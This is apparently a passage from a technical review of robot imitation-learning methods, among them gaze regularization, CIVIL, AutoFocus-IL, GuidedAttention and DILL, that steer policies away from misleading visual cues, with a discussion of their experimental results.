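On ordinary images, combining OREO with gaze worked better than either method alone, so the two seem to help in different ways. When the images displayed the previous action, adding OREO to gaze helped little. OREO raised scores overall, but displaying the previous action lowered its scores as much as it lowered those of plain cloning. Gaze made this drop about a quarter smaller. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between games.

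Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that misleading cues can't affect a policy if the cues don't affect the demonstrator's gaze and the image features contain nothing beyond what the gaze map contains. A useful policy can't meet the second condition, since a gaze map can show that a driver is looking at a traffic light but not whether the light is red. The researchers drop this condition in practice, so the proof motivates their method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

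The researchers acknowledge that the first condition can fail too, because experts sometimes look at distracting things. A driver may glance at a dashboard lamp, or brake for a pedestrian seen only in peripheral vision. The Atari test was a favourable case because the researchers apparently added the previous action to the images after recording, so the players could not have looked at it.

In the CARLA driving simulator, training with gaze raised the driving score by about 8 points on both familiar and new routes. The other evidence from CARLA is maps showing network activity over traffic lights and cyclists, which are weak evidence because the training loss directly rewards them. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) measures the overlap between a policy's attention and predicted human gaze, which is weak evidence for the same reason.

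*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on real robots. Operators steered a two-armed robot while watching its camera feed on an eye-tracking screen. The researchers trained π0.5 with and without the gaze data on 18 tasks and ran each policy 100 times per task. Gaze data raised average success from 55.8% to 66.8% in ordinary scenes and from 40.3% to 50.3% in scenes with moved objects, new appearances or distractors. The gains are nearly equal, so gaze data improved the policy overall without making it noticeably less sensitive to these changes.

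On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also replaced the gaze maps with other targets.

| Attention target in training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Every part of the image equally | 49.5% |
| The centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted by a network | 67.2% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |
| Recorded human gaze, with a much stronger loss | 38.0% |

The content of the maps clearly matters, since uninformative targets did harm. Predicted gaze gave more than half of the benefit without an eye tracker. The last row shows the drawback of treating gaze as an exact guide to what the policy needs.

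### Naming the objects that matter

A person can also state which objects matter. In Dai and colleagues' method, CIVIL, the demonstrator sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and describes them aloud ("pick up the cup"). A segmentation model finds these objects, and the software blacks out the rest of each image. Training then has two phases:

1. An image network and a policy learn from the blacked-out images. Part of the image network's output has to match the markers' positions.
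2. A new image network learns to produce the same output from complete images, which are what the robot will see in use. Software has painted over the markers in these images, so the robot can't come to rely on them.

The second phase partly reintroduces the risk of learning shortcut cues. If the bowl always stands beside the cup, the new network can infer the cup's position from the bowl's and still match the first network's output. To break this correlation, CIVIL can optionally use "play data", recordings of rearranged objects with markers and descriptions but no demonstrated actions. Collecting play data can take less effort than collecting new demonstrations.

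Dai and colleagues tested CIVIL on tasks that separated the intended cues from incidental ones. In one, a real robot arm had to press a button that always had a yellow cup behind it in training but not in testing. In another, a tomato can was always present when the robot had to stir vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it had to scoop meat. CIVIL succeeded more often than two alternatives in all four real-world tasks. This is better evidence than a test in familiar scenes. However, the researchers recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, so it's unclear how often the other policies failed because they followed the yellow cup or the can.

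Other results have more than one explanation. In a simulated task, the demonstrations showed a red block only on the left or right of a table. When the block was in the centre, CIVIL almost always picked it up, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, CIVIL also had play data from random layouts, which plain cloning did not use.

In a user study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for plain cloning, although it trained on slightly fewer demonstrations. Plain cloning failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests, and CIVIL in 15%. The cup always started in the same place, so some of CIVIL's advantage may come from more precise movement.

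CIVIL depends on people naming the right things, and Dai and colleagues warn that they may forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, give the job to a vision-language model. It looks at frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that might appear. A detector then tracks those objects. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the model receives the current frame and the demonstrator's action, and picks the objects that matter for that action. The result is a map $g$, close to 1 near the chosen objects and close to 0 elsewhere, which enters the loss:

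$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert (1-g)\odot \psi(o)^2 \big\rVert$$

AutoFocus-IL penalises activity away from the chosen objects. In CARLA, this raised the driving score from 47.83 to 62.36 on familiar routes and from 12.20 to 30.17 on new ones, slightly above the best method that used human gaze. When icons on the image displayed the previous action, AutoFocus-IL still scored higher than all the other methods, but its scores fell by 28% to 44.73 on familiar routes and by 11% to 26.76 on new ones.

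On a real arm with irrelevant objects in the background, a policy trained with AutoFocus-IL lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 attempts and pulled a pot in 6 of 10, compared with 1 and 0 for plain cloning. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. They show that the policy can work amid clutter, but Gong and colleagues report no test in which the background objects changed places, so they don't show that the cloned policy had relied on a particular object.

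The policy can learn the language model's mistakes. Because the model's judgement of which objects matter is updated only when objects appear or disappear, a pedestrian judged irrelevant on the pavement may still be ignored after stepping into the road. The detector also failed to find the robot's gripper, so the researchers had to train a separate detector for the gripper. A more basic limit is that the model infers the task from the same demonstrations as the policy. Its general knowledge may suggest that a person making coffee wants the cup and not the bowl, but it can't determine whether the colour mattered to someone who always picked up a red cup.

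### Attention points that a person can correct

With gaze maps and named objects, people can influence the policy only during training. Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedAttention*, let them correct it in use as well. For each demonstration, a person clicks on a few important points in the first image, such as the end of a cable and the base of a pole, and a tracker follows them through the recording. The policy's image network learns to predict these points. It represents each one by a feature vector $f$, from which a linear formula gives the point's coordinates:

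$$p = Af + b$$

The part of the policy that generates actions receives only these vectors and the robot's joint readings. If a predicted point is in the wrong place, the user can click on the correct location before the robot starts. The software converts the new coordinates back into a feature vector with $f = A^{+}(p - b)$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, and tracking continues from there.

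Murooka and colleagues compared this method with Diffusion Policy on three simulated tasks, with 90 attempts per condition. One version of their policy received the feature vectors and another received only the coordinates. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Familiar scenes | New positions | New table pattern | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 67.8 | 45.6 | 54.4 | 28.9 |
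| Feature vectors | 83.3 | 55.6 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Feature vectors, corrected | 84.4 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 67.8 |
| Coordinates only | 84.4 | 55.6 | 70.0 | 38.9 |
| Coordinates only, corrected | 87.8 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 63.3 |

Correcting a point intervenes inside the policy, because the camera image stays the same. The large gains show that the policy acts on its points and that misplaced points caused many of the failures. The comparison with Diffusion Policy is less fair, since the corrected versions had human help during the test. The training data also had no deliberately planted misleading cue, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network might find the pole by relying on something that always stands beside it.

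Points can look sensible on screen and still fail to steer the policy. In normal training, the policy randomly receives either its own predicted vectors or vectors that software computes from the clicked points. When trained without this mixture, it still succeeded in 81.1% of familiar scenes on its own, but in only 25.5% when a person supplied correct points.

### The right place but the wrong property

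Gaze, named objects and attention points can direct a policy's attention to a red cup, but they do not specify whether the policy should use the cup's colour or its shape. Results from the two versions of GuidedAttention suggest that this matters. When the table had a new pattern, the version with feature vectors, which can carry information about appearance, succeeded in 45.6% of attempts without correction, compared with 70.0% for the version with coordinates alone.

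However, giving the policy only coordinates is too restrictive for many tasks. In another of CIVIL's simulated tests, the robot has to open a drawer if a bulb is lit and move a sliding door if it isn't. The bulb's coordinates are the same in both cases, so the policy can't use them to choose between the two actions.

With a changed camera viewpoint, there is no single region to ignore. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, a paper from September 2026, start from a list of changes that should not affect the action. Their method, DILL, covers changes in viewpoint, background, lighting and image quality. Two video networks learn from altered copies of robot recordings:

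- The task network learns to give the same clip similar features under two different alterations, and to give different clips different features.
- The domain network does the reverse. It learns to give two different clips similar features if they have the same alteration.

An extra loss discourages overlap between the task features and the domain features. The policy is then also trained to predict the task features of the next few frames and to keep its features for the current image unrelated to the domain features. The robot doesn't need either video network when it runs the policy.

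DILL's main test is Xing and colleagues' swapped-viewpoint experiment in LIBERO. A policy again counts as taking a shortcut when it does a task that was paired with the viewpoint in training.

| Policy | Success, original pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Shortcut, swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| With altered recordings added | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Also predicting ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
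| Separated features, no prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| Full DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

Because the viewpoint and the instruction conflict, these results show that the policy changed which cues it used, not just that it succeeded more often. Data augmentation alone (second row) barely reduced its reliance on the shortcut, while separating task features from domain features nearly eliminated it. Prediction mainly helped the policy maintain its performance under the original pairings, although the paper's title emphasizes prediction.

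Tests on a real arm gave similar results. In training, the camera was always on the left when the instruction named a red target and on the right when it named a blue one. With the sides swapped, plain cloning followed the instruction in 29.7% of attempts and went to the target that matched the viewpoint in 47.2%. DILL followed the instruction in 80.2% of attempts and never took the shortcut. A version that learned from current task features instead of future ones followed the instruction in 83.3% and also never took the shortcut, which again suggests that most of the improvement comes from the separation.

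Kim and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict the viewpoint, lighting or image noise from the features the policy uses to choose actions. Average accuracy was 64.4% for plain cloning and 25.4% for DILL, compared with 21.7% for guessing. A more complex classifier might still find this information.

The method protects mainly against the changes on its list, which included viewpoint, but it also generalised to some others. On three other real tasks with unfamiliar shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter in front of the camera, it succeeded in 82.0% of attempts, compared with 64.0% for plain cloning, though none of these changes had been a misleading cue in training. On LIBERO-Plus, DILL succeeded in 68% to 70% of attempts under each of four kinds of visual change, but in only 21.4% from new starting poses and 2.9% when the instruction was reworded. It does not address reliance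 on pose readings, which the gradient adjustment of Lu and colleagues targets.

Someone also has to decide what belongs on the list, and Kim and colleagues point out that this depends on the task. For example, if a coloured mat marks where a cup should go, a policy that has learned to ignore the table's appearance may put the cup in the wrong place.
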